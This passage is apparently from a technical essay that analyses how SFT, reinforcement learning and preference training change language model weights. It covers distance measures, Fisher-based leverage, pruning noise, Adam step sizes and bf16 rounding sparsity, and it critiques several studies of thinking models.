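| Coordination | Applying parts of the change separately and together, and comparing the effects | The separate effects add up to the joint effect, or one part has nearly all of it |

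## What the distance between two sets of weights measures

The relative distance gives the size of the whole delta as one number and measures none of these five properties. Lan and colleagues took the large values for the two Qwen pairs, 7.9% and 3.8%, as support for their hypothesis. That inference works only if distance and behaviour are at least roughly correlated, and often they aren't.

### Moving the weights without changing the model

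Like most current transformers, the Qwen models use a gated feed-forward part with three matrices. The gate and up matrices each turn the input into a longer vector. The block passes the gate vector through a fixed curve f, multiplies the result entry by entry (⊙) with the up vector, and sends the product through the down matrix:

output = (f(input × gate) ⊙ (input × up)) × down

Multiplying every weight in the up matrix by 1.1 and dividing every weight in the down matrix by 1.1 leaves the output unchanged, because the product in the middle grows by a factor of 1.1 and the down matrix shrinks it by the same factor. Yet the up matrix has moved by 10% of its length and the down matrix by 9.1%. If these two matrices hold half of the model's squared length, the new model is 6.8% away from the old one, not far below the distance for the smaller Qwen pair, and it gives the same answer to every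 question. With a factor of 2, it would be 56% away.

Attention weights can also change without affecting the outputs, because scaling up the value matrix and scaling down the output matrix by the same factor cancel out. Shuffling the entries of the middle vector, with a matching shuffle in all three feed-forward matrices, doesn't change the outputs either, and it moves the weights even further.

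So distance alone can't establish that two models behave differently, or how differently. There is little reason, though, to attribute the 7.9% to such a rescaling. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is flat along the rescaling, so it has no particular tendency to move the weights that way.

There is also some evidence against such a rescaling, which would enlarge one of the up and down matrices and shrink the other. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared four base models with thinking models that DeepSeek had distilled from them. In each thinking model, the singular values of the two matrices had changed by almost the same average factor (0.972 and 0.971 in the smallest model). Opposite rescalings of individual entries could still cancel out in these averages. A more direct test for the Qwen pairs would be to rescale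 and reorder one model to match the other as closely as possible before measuring the distance.

### Two models with a common ancestor

If the two models in a pair came from one checkpoint, the delta between them is A − B, the difference between the changes that training made to each. Its squared length is

|A − B|² = |A|² + |B|² − 2 A·B

Two unrelated directions among billions of weights are almost exactly at right angles, so the last term is close to zero. If each model moved a distance r in unrelated directions, they would end up about r√2 apart. On that assumption, the models in the smaller Qwen pair would have needed to move only 5.6% each, and those in the larger pair 2.7%.

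Ordinary direct models can move that far. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, measured how far dozens of stages of training had moved the weights of openly released models, including these:

| Model | Kind | Distance from its base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | direct | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | direct | 1.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | direct | 2.6% |
| Olmo 2 7B, after SFT | direct | 3.9% |
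| SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct | direct | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | thinking | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | direct | 15.7% |

Two direct models that had each moved as far as SmolLM2-Instruct, in unrelated directions, would be 9.0% apart. They would be farther apart than the smaller Qwen pair, even though neither would think at length. Real training runs from one base usually share some changes, such as learning a chat format, which would bring the models closer together. The missing comparison between two heavily trained direct models is important because it would show how much closer.

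The last two rows come closest to a fair comparison, because both models started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The direct model moved further, but much of its movement may have little to do with what it learned. In every type of matrix that He and Cao examined, its singular values were about 0.90 times those of the base model, and shrinking a matrix uniformly by 10% moves it by 10% of its length. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, would produce this pattern over a long training run. In the thinking model, most types of matrix shrank by only 3 to 5%.

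Olmo 3's developers released every stage, but its Instruct and Think models did not come from parallel runs. Ettinger and colleagues began the Instruct model's SFT from the fine-tuned Think checkpoint. Shiromani measured both models from the base and found that the seven-billion-weight Instruct model was 16.2% away after SFT, and the Think model 15.0%. The 16.2% therefore includes all of the Think model's SFT, plus the training that then turned long reasoning off.

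If the later training moved the weights at right angles to the earlier move, the length of that later move was √(16.2² − 15.0²), or about 6.1%. It would be longer if the later training partly undid the earlier changes, and shorter if it continued in the same direction. The comparison shows that distance from the base is useless for telling these two models apart, although only the Think model reasons at length.

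### How strongly the outputs respond

A better measure would account for how much a change in the weights affects the model's outputs. We can derive such a measure from the scores that the model turns into token probabilities. A small step along a delta changes the score of token y by s(y). The standard measure of how much the probabilities have changed is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability), with each token weighted by its new probability.

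The log ratio for token y is s(y) − A, where A is whatever constant makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Let m be the mean of s under the old probabilities and v its variance. For a small step, A is approximately m + v/2. The new probabilities favour the tokens whose scores rose, and under them the mean of s is approximately m + v. So

KL ≈ (m + v) − (m + v/2) = v/2

Only the variance is left, because raising every score by the same amount changes no probability. If two tokens each have a probability of one half and the score of one rises by 0.2, the variance is 0.01 and the KL divergence is 0.005. If one of the tokens instead starts with a probability of 99%, the same rise gives a KL divergence of only 0.0002.

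Each s(y) adds up contributions from all the weight changes δ₁, δ₂ and so on. The variance therefore has a term for every weight and for every pair of weights:

v = Σᵢ Σⱼ Fᵢⱼ δᵢ δⱼ

The table of coefficients F, averaged over the positions in a text, is the Fisher information. Suppose a model has two weights, with F₁₁ = 100, F₂₂ = 1 and no pair terms. Changing the first weight by 0.01 gives a KL divergence of 0.005, and changing the second by 0.01 gives 0.00005, so two changes of the same distance can differ a hundredfold in effect. The rescaling of the up and down matrices changes the weights but gives a KL divergence of zero.

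Shiromani computed v exactly for each delta, on about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code, and compared it with the value for random noise:

leverage = (KL / distance²) along the delta ÷ (KL / distance²) along random directions

A delta with a leverage of 1 affects the outputs no more than random noise of the same length. The stages of training differ enormously:

| Stage | Relative distance | Leverage |
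|---|---|---|
| Late stretches of pretraining | 37–38% | 0.78–0.95 |
| SFT | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning from the base model | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| Training on preference pairs | 0.04–0.14% | 378–22,570 |
| RLVR after preference pairs | 0.07–0.11% | 410–665 |

The top three rows all use Olmo 3 with seven billion weights. The other two add Tülu 3, an earlier model family from the same institute. The row for preference pairs also includes Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B.

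The pretraining result is the most surprising. Those stretches include hundreds of thousands of training steps and moved the weights more than twice as far as SFT, but in a direction that affects the outputs about as much as random noise would. Shiromani explains this with a simple model of late training. In steep directions, where the outputs respond strongly, each batch of examples pushes the weights harder, but the loss also pulls them back harder. The two effects cancel, so the weights wander equally far in all directions.

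Shiromani's measurements within the main part of pretraining fit this well for prose, where stretches of 30,000 to a million steps had a leverage of 0.6 to 1.5. They fit less well for mathematics and code, where leverage reached 25, so some real learning evidently continued in those areas.

The Think model's SFT and the five reinforcement learning runs started from the same base model, but SFT moved the weights about 100 to 235 times as far. Based on squared distance alone, its effect would be 10,000 to 55,000 times as large, but multiplying squared distance by leverage gives a ratio of only about 100 to 200. This ratio is an extrapolation, because the formula for small steps holds for only about the first 3 to 10% of the way along the SFT deltas.

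Most of the hundredfold gap in the table seems to come from how far each stage moved the weights, so the table should not be read as a ranking of training methods. Leverage falls as training moves the weights further, and SFT moved them much further than the other stages did. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-7B on chat data and found a leverage of 804 once SFT had moved the weights by 0.05%, 235 at 0.1% and 79 at 0.3%. At equal distances, the released reinforcement learning deltas had only 1.2 to 4.5 times the leverage of this SFT run.

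Small choices in the recipe also have a large influence. Shiromani repeated the preference training of a small Olmo 2 model twice and got almost exactly the released result, a distance of 0.086% and 0.085% against 0.085%, and a leverage of 1,447 and 1,504 against 1,452. A plainer recipe from the same checkpoint had five to six times less leverage at the same distance. The main causes were a loss that averages over the length of each answer and a batch of 128 examples instead of 8, and they had this effect only in combination. (Storing the weights in bf16, which rounds many small changes away, altered the leverage by only about 3% in this case.)

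Leverage measures change much better than distance does, but it doesn't measure reasoning. It averages over ordinary text, while the decision whether to check a step or to stop may depend on a few tokens in a long answer. After SFT, the Olmo 3 Instruct and Think models have leverages of 5.7 and 5.4, and are as hard to tell apart by leverage as by distance.

Distance can be just as poor a guide to changes in test scores. Preference training moved the weights of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 2 by 0.088% and raised its score on 200 MATH-500 problems from 16% to 31%. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct had moved 15.7% from its base, but both scored 49%. Shiromani used raw prompts that suit base models, so the Instruct model's score understates what it can do.

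Before running the tests, Shiromani also registered a prediction based on distance. Extending a model's delta by half should preserve at least half of the gain in score if training had moved the model by less than 1%, and lose more than half if training had moved it further. The prediction was right in all three cases where it could be checked on GSM8K, and in one of five on MATH-500. Most deltas had too small a gain to check, so the result is weak evidence either way.

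### Why dropping half of a large delta does so much damage

In drop-and-rescale, let k be the share of the delta that survives, so that each surviving entry δ becomes δ/k. The error is δ(1 − k)/k when the entry survives and −δ when it doesn't, so the average squared error is

k × δ²(1 − k)²/k² + (1 − k) × δ² = δ² (1 − k)/k

Across all entries, drop-and-rescale is equivalent to keeping the whole delta and adding noise whose length is √((1 − k)/k) times the delta's length. When half of the entries are kept (k = 0.5), the noise is as long as the delta. When 1% are kept (k = 0.01), it is about ten times as long.

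| What gets pruned | Its size | Share kept | Size of the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta of the smaller Qwen pair | 7.9% | 50% | 7.9% |
| Delta of the larger Qwen pair | 3.8% | 50% | 3.8% |
| A delta of 0.55% | 0.55% | 10% | 1.6% |
| A delta of 0.55% | 0.55% | 1% | 5.5% |
| All of a model's weights | 100% | 90% | 33% |

This makes the collapse that Lan and colleagues found much less puzzling. Dropping half of the smaller pair's delta adds nearly five times as much noise as dropping 90% of a delta of 0.55%. Yu and colleagues saw the same effect when they applied the procedure to the full weights instead of the deltas (last row). Dropping 10% of the weights cut WizardMath-13B's score on GSM8K from 64.2% to 0.4%.

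Shiromani's measurements of random noise in Qwen2.5-0.5B imply a KL divergence of about 98 times the squared distance, or 0.61 per token for noise of 7.9% and 0.14 for noise of 3.8%. At 0.61, the tokens the disturbed model tends to produce are on average 1.8 times as probable as they were before, and such errors compound over a long answer. These figures come from a much smaller and older model, and pruning noise falls most heavily on the weights that changed most, so they suggest only that noise alone could plausibly cause a collapse.

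Size does not yet fully explain which models survive pruning. The larger Qwen pair collapsed with noise of 3.8%, while a delta of 0.55% would produce noise of 5.5% at the most extreme pruning rate, 99%. If models can survive 5.5%, something other than the amount of noise must have broken the Qwen model. But the 0.55% is the distance between two models that Yu and colleagues merged, not the size of a delta that survived losing 99% of its entries.

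The model that did survive was WizardMath-70B. Yu and colleagues describe such deltas by the range of their entries. Converting that range into a relative distance requires knowing how large the weights are and how the changes are spread within that range. If WizardMath-70B moved by 0.3%, for example, it survived noise of only 3%.

Shiromani's study allows a sharper prediction, and it undercuts the use of pruning as a test of coordination. The errors that pruning makes in different weights are independent and average zero. In the formula for v, all the terms for pairs of weights therefore cancel on average, and only the terms for single weights remain. Randomly flipping the signs of a delta's entries has the same effect on the pair terms. The expected damage then depends on how much stronger the real delta's effect is than that of a copy with random signs:

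damage / effect of the whole delta ≈ (1 − k) / (k × sign ratio)

Here the sign ratio is the KL divergence of the real delta divided by that of the copies with random signs. The damage is the KL divergence between the pruned and unpruned models.

Shiromani tested this on six released deltas. One, from reinforcement learning on a small Olmo 2 model, had a sign ratio of 474. Keeping 50%, 10% and 1% of that delta caused damage of 0.2%, 2.0% and 22%, against predictions of 0.2%, 1.9% and 21%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a sign ratio of 18.4, keeping 50% and 10% caused damage of 4.8% and 53%, against predictions of 5.4% and 49%. The formula held within about a factor of two as long as the predicted damage was below 50%. It broke down at around 100%, where pruning had in effect failed.

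For the SFT deltas of Olmo 3, the sign ratios were 3.5 for Instruct and 3.0 for Think. The formula predicts damage of 29% and 33% when half of the entries are kept, and more than 250% for both when a tenth are kept. On this estimate, pruning 90% of the entries should ruin the direct model as well as the thinking one. Yu and colleagues could prune their models easily because fine-tuning was lighter in 2023.

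Under the formula, a delta also tolerates more pruning relative to its effect when the changes in different weights pull the outputs in the same direction, because the sign ratio is then high. A collapse at 50% therefore suggests a low sign ratio, contrary to the natural reading, or a delta too large for the formula to apply. The deltas in the Qwen pairs may well be too large. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, at 11.9% from its base, already suffered about twice the predicted damage at 50%. Dependence between changes could account for part of such an excess, as could an increase in the model's sensitivity as more weights are pruned. Adding random noise of matching size to each weight of the unpruned Thinking model would help separate these explanations. If the noise caused the same collapse, coordination would not be needed to explain it.

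### Looking for coordination in the weights

Independent noise would also produce the bell-shaped distribution of the Qwen differences. This is a practical concern because the late stretches of Olmo 3's pretraining changed essentially every weight and moved the weight vector by more than a third of its length, with no more effect than noise. If one Qwen model went through more late pretraining than the other, part of the 7.9% could be such drift.

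The sign ratio distinguishes a structured delta from noise. It was 0.8 to 0.9 for late pretraining, 3.0 to 3.5 for SFT, and 354 to 1,226 for reinforcement learning from the base model. A high ratio shows that weight changes agree, but not that they are coordinated, since it is also compatible with changes that merely add up. If two weight changes each raise the same token's score by 0.1, together they raise it by 0.2. This quadruples the KL divergence compared with either change alone, even though each change has its full effect on the score without the other.

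He and Cao compared base models with 1 to 14 billion weights to direct and thinking models trained from them, and also intervened on the weights. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pieces, each of which links an input direction to an output direction with a strength called the singular value. Training had multiplied nearly all the singular values in a matrix by about the same factor, and had rotated the input and output directions by nearly the same amount.

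To test whether the two rotations depend on each other, He and Cao undid the rotation on one side of every attention matrix and left the other side as it was. They then rebuilt the missing rotation by copying it from the intact side. These are the GSM8K scores for the models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B:

| Model | Original | One rotation undone | Rotation copied from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
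| Instruct | 85.1% | 0% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 62.9% | 0% | 61.5% |

The models with one rotation undone produced nonsense and scored zero on all four tests. Most of the rebuilt models recovered most of their performance, but copying worked less reliably in the feed-forward matrices, and the feed-forward version of the largest thinking model still collapsed.

This looks like exactly the kind of evidence that the argument about a global change needs, with parts that work together and fail apart. It is much weaker than it looks, because noise can produce the same result. Take a matrix with 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and add 0.01 in the top right corner:

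| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix | (1.01, 0; 0, 1) | (1.01, 0.01; 0, 1) |
| Rotation of the output directions | none | 22.4° |
| Rotation of the input directions | none | 22.6° |

The addition is only 0.7% as long as the matrix, but it rotates both sets of directions a long way. This happens because the two strengths are almost equal, so the choice of directions is nearly arbitrary. The rotation must be nearly the same on both sides, or the matrix would have changed much more than it did. Undoing the rotation on only one side then changes the matrix by about 39% of its length.

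Real weight matrices have a thousand or more singular values, many of them very close together, so almost any small change will rotate neighbouring directions in this way. The collapse then follows from separating two halves of one description of the matrix, even if training coordinated nothing. He and Cao's comparison model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is a base model with different pretraining, and it showed the pattern much less strongly. Its weights are too far from the original model's to serve as a control for small changes. A better control would be the original base model with added noise of the same length as the delta.

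Even if we accept the shared rotation as reported, it isn't specific to long reasoning, because He and Cao found it in both direct and thinking models, and after both reinforcement learning and SFT. Their tests also limited each answer to 1,024 tokens. The smaller thinking model averaged 912 tokens on MATH-500, so many of its answers must have hit that limit. The recovered scores are therefore poor evidence that the rebuilt models could still reason at length.

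The thinking models did differ from the direct ones in how the singular values of the attention output matrix changed. They grew by a factor of 1.36 to 1.41 in all four thinking models, compared with a factor of 0.90 to 1.00 in the direct models. A single distance for the whole model cannot show how much more this matrix changed than the rest. In the smallest thinking model, it must have moved by at least 35% of its own length, three times the figure for the model as a whole.

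He and Cao suggest that the enlargement concentrates the model's probabilities on fewer tokens, so that the token that ends the answer is less likely to come up when the model could either stop or continue. This would be a simple mechanism, with one number per layer. But all four thinking models came from DeepSeek's distillation, so the enlargement could result from that company's training setup. He and Cao also kept the enlargement at 1.4 when they replaced the thinking models' singular values to see whether the models would still score as well, so those experiments did not test whether the answers would be shorter without it.

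## How the training method decides which weights move

DeepSeek taught models to reason at length by two methods, which changed very different shares of their weights. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that 86% of the weights kept their values. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B by SFT on long solutions, and *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that only 2.8% of the weights did. This comparison proves little by itself because the two models also differ enormously in size. But similar gaps appear between models trained from the same base, and simple arithmetic about training explains most of them.

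### How far Adam moves a weight

Most developers train language models with an optimiser called Adam, which converts gradients into steps. The gradient for a weight is the slope of the loss as that weight changes. Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

step = η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, a number that the developer sets. If all the gradients were ten times as large, m and √v would both be ten times as large, and the step would stay the same. A constant gradient gives a step of exactly η. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, prove that no step can exceed 10η under the default settings of PyTorch, a common training library. Under the settings that many developers of large models prefer, the limit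 is about 1.4η.

Nearly every weight takes part. In Miahi and Belilovsky's RLVR runs, about 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step.

If T steps all push a weight the same way, it moves by about ηT. If the gradients are random, averaging makes each step smaller than η, but each gradient influences the next ten or so steps, and its effects add up to one full step of size η. The weight therefore follows a random walk and ends up about η√T from where it started.

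For a weight of size 0.02, this gives:

| | Learning rate | Steps | Random steps | Steps that all agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long SFT run | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 | 0.001 (5%) | 0.1 (500%) |
| Short RLVR run | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 0.00003 (0.16%) | 0.001 (5%) |

Miahi and Belilovsky measured median weight sizes of 0.010 to 0.018 in five models. Relative distance depends on the root mean square, which is somewhat higher, so 0.02 is a reasonable estimate for it.

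This estimate gives about the right orders of magnitude, even though it doesn't depend on what the model learns. Shiromani measured distances of 0.06–0.15% for reinforcement learning from a base model and 15–16% for SFT on Olmo 3. The SFT figure is above the estimate for random steps and far below the one for perfect agreement, as expected if the steps agreed only partly. Real runs also lower the learning rate during training, and minimizing the loss moves some weights back.

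In Miahi and Belilovsky's tests, reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so developers can't simply choose a higher rate. The small movement of the weights is therefore partly a requirement for this kind of training to work.

### Sparse changes from reinforcement learning

Mukherjee and colleagues compared released models before and after reinforcement learning, a term they use to include training on preference pairs. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights did not change. The 96% comes from preference training, while four models trained with rewards on reasoning problems ranged from 68.5% to 86%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) left only 6–15% unchanged.

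The changes from reinforcement learning were spread about evenly across layers and matrix types, but the normalisation weights hardly changed. The nearly full rank of these changes may be due in large part to bf16 rounding. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that in the reinforcement learning stage of a small Olmo 2 model, only 3% of the directions in the change were stronger than rounding alone could produce.

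Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start, adjusting only the weights that had ended up different the first time. In the run with PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted model scored 72.2% on MATH500, against 69.8% for the fully trained one, and 90.5% of the two models' weights matched. That match is less impressive than it sounds, because the released PRIME model already shared 77% of its weights with its starting model. All the weights matched to within 0.0001, but that is a loose test because it allows any weight smaller than about 0.016 to differ by at least one bf16 step.

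The higher score shows that most of the weights could have stayed fixed from the start without hurting performance. But the trainable weights were spread over the whole network, and the researchers needed a full training run to find them, so the result doesn't show that a small local edit would have been enough. PRIME also started from a model that had gone through SFT, so the experiment tests how an existing reasoner improves more than how long reasoning first appears.

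Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the sparsity comes from the training data, because a model needs to change little to learn from text it already finds probable. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on correct answers it had written itself, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same, even though this is a form of SFT. Preference training on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged.

Adam complicates this explanation because it rescales gradients, so weak gradients don't by themselves give small steps. For the weights to change less overall, successive steps would have to cancel more often on familiar data, or the runs would also have to differ in learning rate or length. Some of the comparisons use released models, whose training could have differed in all of these ways.

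### What rounding hides

Many training programs keep each weight in 32 bits and round a copy of it to bf16 for the model's computations. Small steps add up in the 32-bit version, but the rounded copy changes only after the weight has moved more than halfway to the next bf16 value. Developers usually release the rounded copy, so a weight that moved less than that looks unchanged.

Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a weight that starts on one of them has to move by 0.00006 before its bf16 copy changes. The short RLVR run in the table moves it about half that far, while the SFT run moves it about 16 times that far.

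Smaller weights have finer steps, and so change more easily. On average, the movement has to exceed about 0.28% of the weight's size. If the weights and their movements both follow bell curves centred on zero, with typical sizes s and d, then

share unchanged ≈ (2/π) × arctan(0.0028 × s / d)

The formula predicts that 4% of weights keep their values in the SFT run, where d/s is 5%, and 67% in the RLVR run, where d/s is 0.16%. These shares are close to those researchers find in released models, though the formula assumes that both kinds of training move every weight.

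Mukherjee and colleagues counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu and colleagues object that bf16 steps vary in size with the weight, so no fixed tolerance suits all of them. Two weights of 0.000001 and 0.000002 are more than 100 bf16 steps apart, but would count as equal. Zhu and colleagues used a relative tolerance instead, which for bf16 values is equivalent to requiring an exact match:

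| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | SFT on DeepSeek's long solutions | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | five RLVR runs | 36–54% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | two RLVR runs | 80% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR | 91.7% |

Across all their models, RLVR left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, and SFT left 0.6–18.8%. The gap is still large, but reinforcement learning's updates look less sparse than in the earlier study. The tolerance can explain only part of the difference between the studies, because it can hide a change of one bf16 step only in weights below about 0.002, roughly a tenth of the total. The choice of models probably matters more, since the lowest percentages of unchanged weights under RLVR come from an unusually long run of more than 3,000 steps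 and a successor to it.

Experiments also support rounding as a cause. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared. They also cite Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that storing the weights in 32 bits removed most of the sparsity without improving performance.

Altaf accidentally found the same effect in ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. In his first runs, he stored the weights in bf16, and 77–98% of them never changed. After he switched to 32 bits, at most 0.001% stayed the same. Storing the weights only in bf16 loses more than rounding a copy does, because every step too small to change a weight is lost for good. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that training with bf16 weights needs higher learning rates to make up for the lost steps.

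Training may have moved a weight by too little to change its value in the released model. These small movements may even be useful. In *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026), reinforcement learning with bf16 copies of the weights needed more iterations to reach the same reward than with FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps. Rounding each weight up or down at random, with probabilities that depended on its exact 32-bit value, closed the gap. This gave even tiny movements some chance of affecting the model.

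Rounding could also explain why the normalisation weights hardly change. They are typically around 1, and a weight of that size has to move by at least 0.002 before it rounds to a new bf16 value. That is about 60 times the random movement in the short RLVR run.

For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the formula predicts that 8,000 random steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ would leave about 36% of the weights unchanged, far below the 86% that Mukherjee and colleagues found. The actual steps may have cancelled each other out more than random ones would, or the learning rate or typical weight size may differ from those assumed here. The formula also ignores any penalty for drifting from the original model, which can pull the weights back towards their starting values.

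### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has an underlying bias toward changing certain weights, which rounding only makes visible. They describe three stages, or gates, that shape each update.

The first gate limits how much the model's outputs can change in one step, usually by restricting how far the probabilities of the model's attempts can shift during RLVR. This also limits how far the weights can move. If every direction in weight space has a Fisher information of at least μ, a step that changes the outputs by a KL divergence of at most K can't be longer than √(2K/μ). With K = 0.005 and μ = 1, for example, the limit is 0.1.

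This limit is weaker than it seems because some directions of weight change don't affect the outputs, such as rescaling the up and down matrices in opposite ways. For the whole network, μ is therefore zero and there is no limit. Zhu and colleagues assume a positive μ only for the directions that training uses. The limit also applies only to a single step, and thousands of steps can add up to a much larger change.

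The second gate is the structure the weights acquired in pretraining. Zhu and colleagues expect updates to avoid directions in which a change strongly affects the outputs. Measuring those directions directly took too much computation, so they used what they called principal weights as a substitute. These are the largest entries in each matrix after it is rebuilt from only its largest singular values. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than expected by chance, and small weights more often.

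The third gate is bf16 rounding, which hides the smallest updates.

The third gate could explain much of the evidence for the second. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights have to move further before their stored value changes. When Zhu and colleagues excluded the small principal weights, the overlap between the remaining principal weights and the changed weights fell even further, as it would if rounding were the only cause.

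They also tried to test the second gate by intervention. Before training Qwen3-4B-Base, they rotated or reordered parts of the attention matrices in two layers in ways that left the model's outputs unchanged. In those layers, the positions that changed during training overlapped with those from an ordinary run only as much as chance would predict, while the overlap stayed high in the other layers. This shows that the starting weights influence which positions change. But the rotation also moves the small weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if weight size and rounding were the whole explanation.

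In their most practical test, Zhu and colleagues froze part of the model during RLVR. The model learned most slowly when only the principal half of the weights could change. When training could change the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, the model closely followed the unrestricted run and reached similar accuracy. Zhu and colleagues chose these weights using only the pretrained model, whereas Mukherjee and colleagues needed a full training run first. Rounding may have contributed to these results too, since updates to large weights take longer to reach the bf16 copy. Repeating the test with 32-bit computation would show how much of the preference for small and non-principal weights comes from rounding.

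### Thinking and non-thinking examples from the same problems

Testing whether the strategy itself affects density requires changing the strategy while keeping the training method fixed. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* appears to do this. It compares three models that Huan and colleagues had trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, two by SFT on a teacher model's solutions to mathematics problems and the third by reinforcement learning. The teacher wrote long solutions in its thinking mode for one SFT model and shorter solutions without that mode for the other.

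The paper reports that about 98% of weights changed in each of the three models, with a spread of only 0.03 percentage points. The match between the two SFT models would be excellent evidence that learning a new strategy doesn't affect the share of weights that change. But the figure for reinforcement learning contradicts Zhu and colleagues, who found that only 31.7% of weights changed in what appears to be the same model.

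A different tolerance can't explain this, because Zhu and colleagues in effect counted every difference between two bf16 files, and adding a tolerance could only lower that count. Comparing 32-bit files would raise the count but would not explain the sizes of the changes. The two SFT runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, fifty times the 10⁻⁶ used in the reinforcement learning run, yet the total change reported for reinforcement learning is within about 1% of the totals for both SFT models.

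The normalisation weights look even more suspicious. The same 55.23% of them changed in all three models, although reinforcement learning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ should barely change any. All of this would make sense if the researchers had accidentally subtracted a different reference model, such as the post-trained Qwen3-14B, because its distance from the base would dominate all three comparisons. The paper's count of 1.44 billion changed weights is also about a tenth of 97.8% of a 14-billion-weight model, which suggests at least one error in the table. None of this proves which file they used, but Zhu and colleagues' figure for reinforcement learning is much more credible.

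The settings of these runs also allow a better test of the Adam estimate:

| Training of Qwen3-14B-Base | Learning rate | Optimiser steps | Predicted unchanged | Zhu and colleagues' count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with thinking | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 138 | 6% | 18.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10⁻⁶ | about 560 | 75% | 68.3% |

The step counts were calculated from the reported amounts of data and batch sizes, with four optimiser steps for each of the 140 rounds of reinforcement learning. The prediction for SFT is too low, perhaps partly because the learning rate fell during the run. Still, the estimate predicts most of the gap using only the learning rate, the number of steps and a typical weight size. The two models performed about equally well on mathematics, so the gap doesn't reflect how much mathematics each had learned.

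The estimate also predicts that SFT with and without thinking will change about the same share of weights, since both used the same learning rate and nearly the same number of steps. If the published figures were computed against the wrong reference model, they can't confirm this prediction, and the changed weights would need to be recounted against the correct base.

### Six losses on the same solutions

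Density does not measure the direction of a change. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) compared directions by training the same model on the same solutions with each of six losses. They started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, the direct model in Lan and colleagues' smaller pair. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote four solutions to each of about 40,000 mathematics problems, and a checker marked the answers.

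The losses differ mainly in how they use the marks:

- SFT imitates all the solutions, right or wrong.
- RFT imitates only the correct ones.
- RIFT weights each solution by its reward.
- DFT ignores the marks and weights each token by the probability that the model already gives it.
- Offline GRPO scores each solution against the others for the same problem, as DeepSeek's reinforcement learning does, but the solutions stay fixed.
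- DPO trains on pairs of a better and a worse solution.

Nikolich and colleagues also ran ordinary, online GRPO, in which the model writes its own attempts. All the runs applied LoRA only to the attention matrices, so the experiment can't show which parts of a network each loss would change if all the weights were trainable.

They compared the deltas by cosine, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles:

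| Loss | Cosine with SFT | Length of the delta |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 2.84 |
| RFT | 0.98 | 2.82 |
| RIFT | 0.97 | 3.04 |
| Offline GRPO | 0.74 | not reported |
| DFT | 0.57 | not reported |
| DPO | 0.06 | about 13 times shorter than SFT |
| Online GRPO | 0.025 | 0.30 |

Removing the wrong solutions hardly changed the direction of training. Letting the model write its own solutions changed it almost completely, far more than applying GRPO's scoring to fixed solutions did. The source of the training text evidently matters a lot, which fits Mukherjee and colleagues' emphasis on data close to the model's own output.

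The small cosines should be interpreted with some caution. DPO used a tenth of the learning rate and about 1,800 pairs, while the other fixed-data losses used some 75,000 solutions. In a separate test, changing the learning rate tenfold alone lowered the cosine between two SFT runs to about 0.55. SFT runs that differed only in their random seed had cosines of 0.07 to 0.36, because LoRA starts from random numbers. But interpolating between two such runs caused no rise in error, and their strongest output directions agreed almost perfectly, so two deltas can be nearly at right angles and still amount to the same solution. The random start can't explain the DPO result, because every loss in the main comparison started from the same random numbers.

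The DPO model reasoned at greater length than the SFT model, though its weight delta was far smaller. On the AIME 2026 problems that each model solved, the median answer was 5,100 characters long for DPO and 1,100 for SFT. All nine of DPO's correct solutions included a checking step, and none of SFT's three did.

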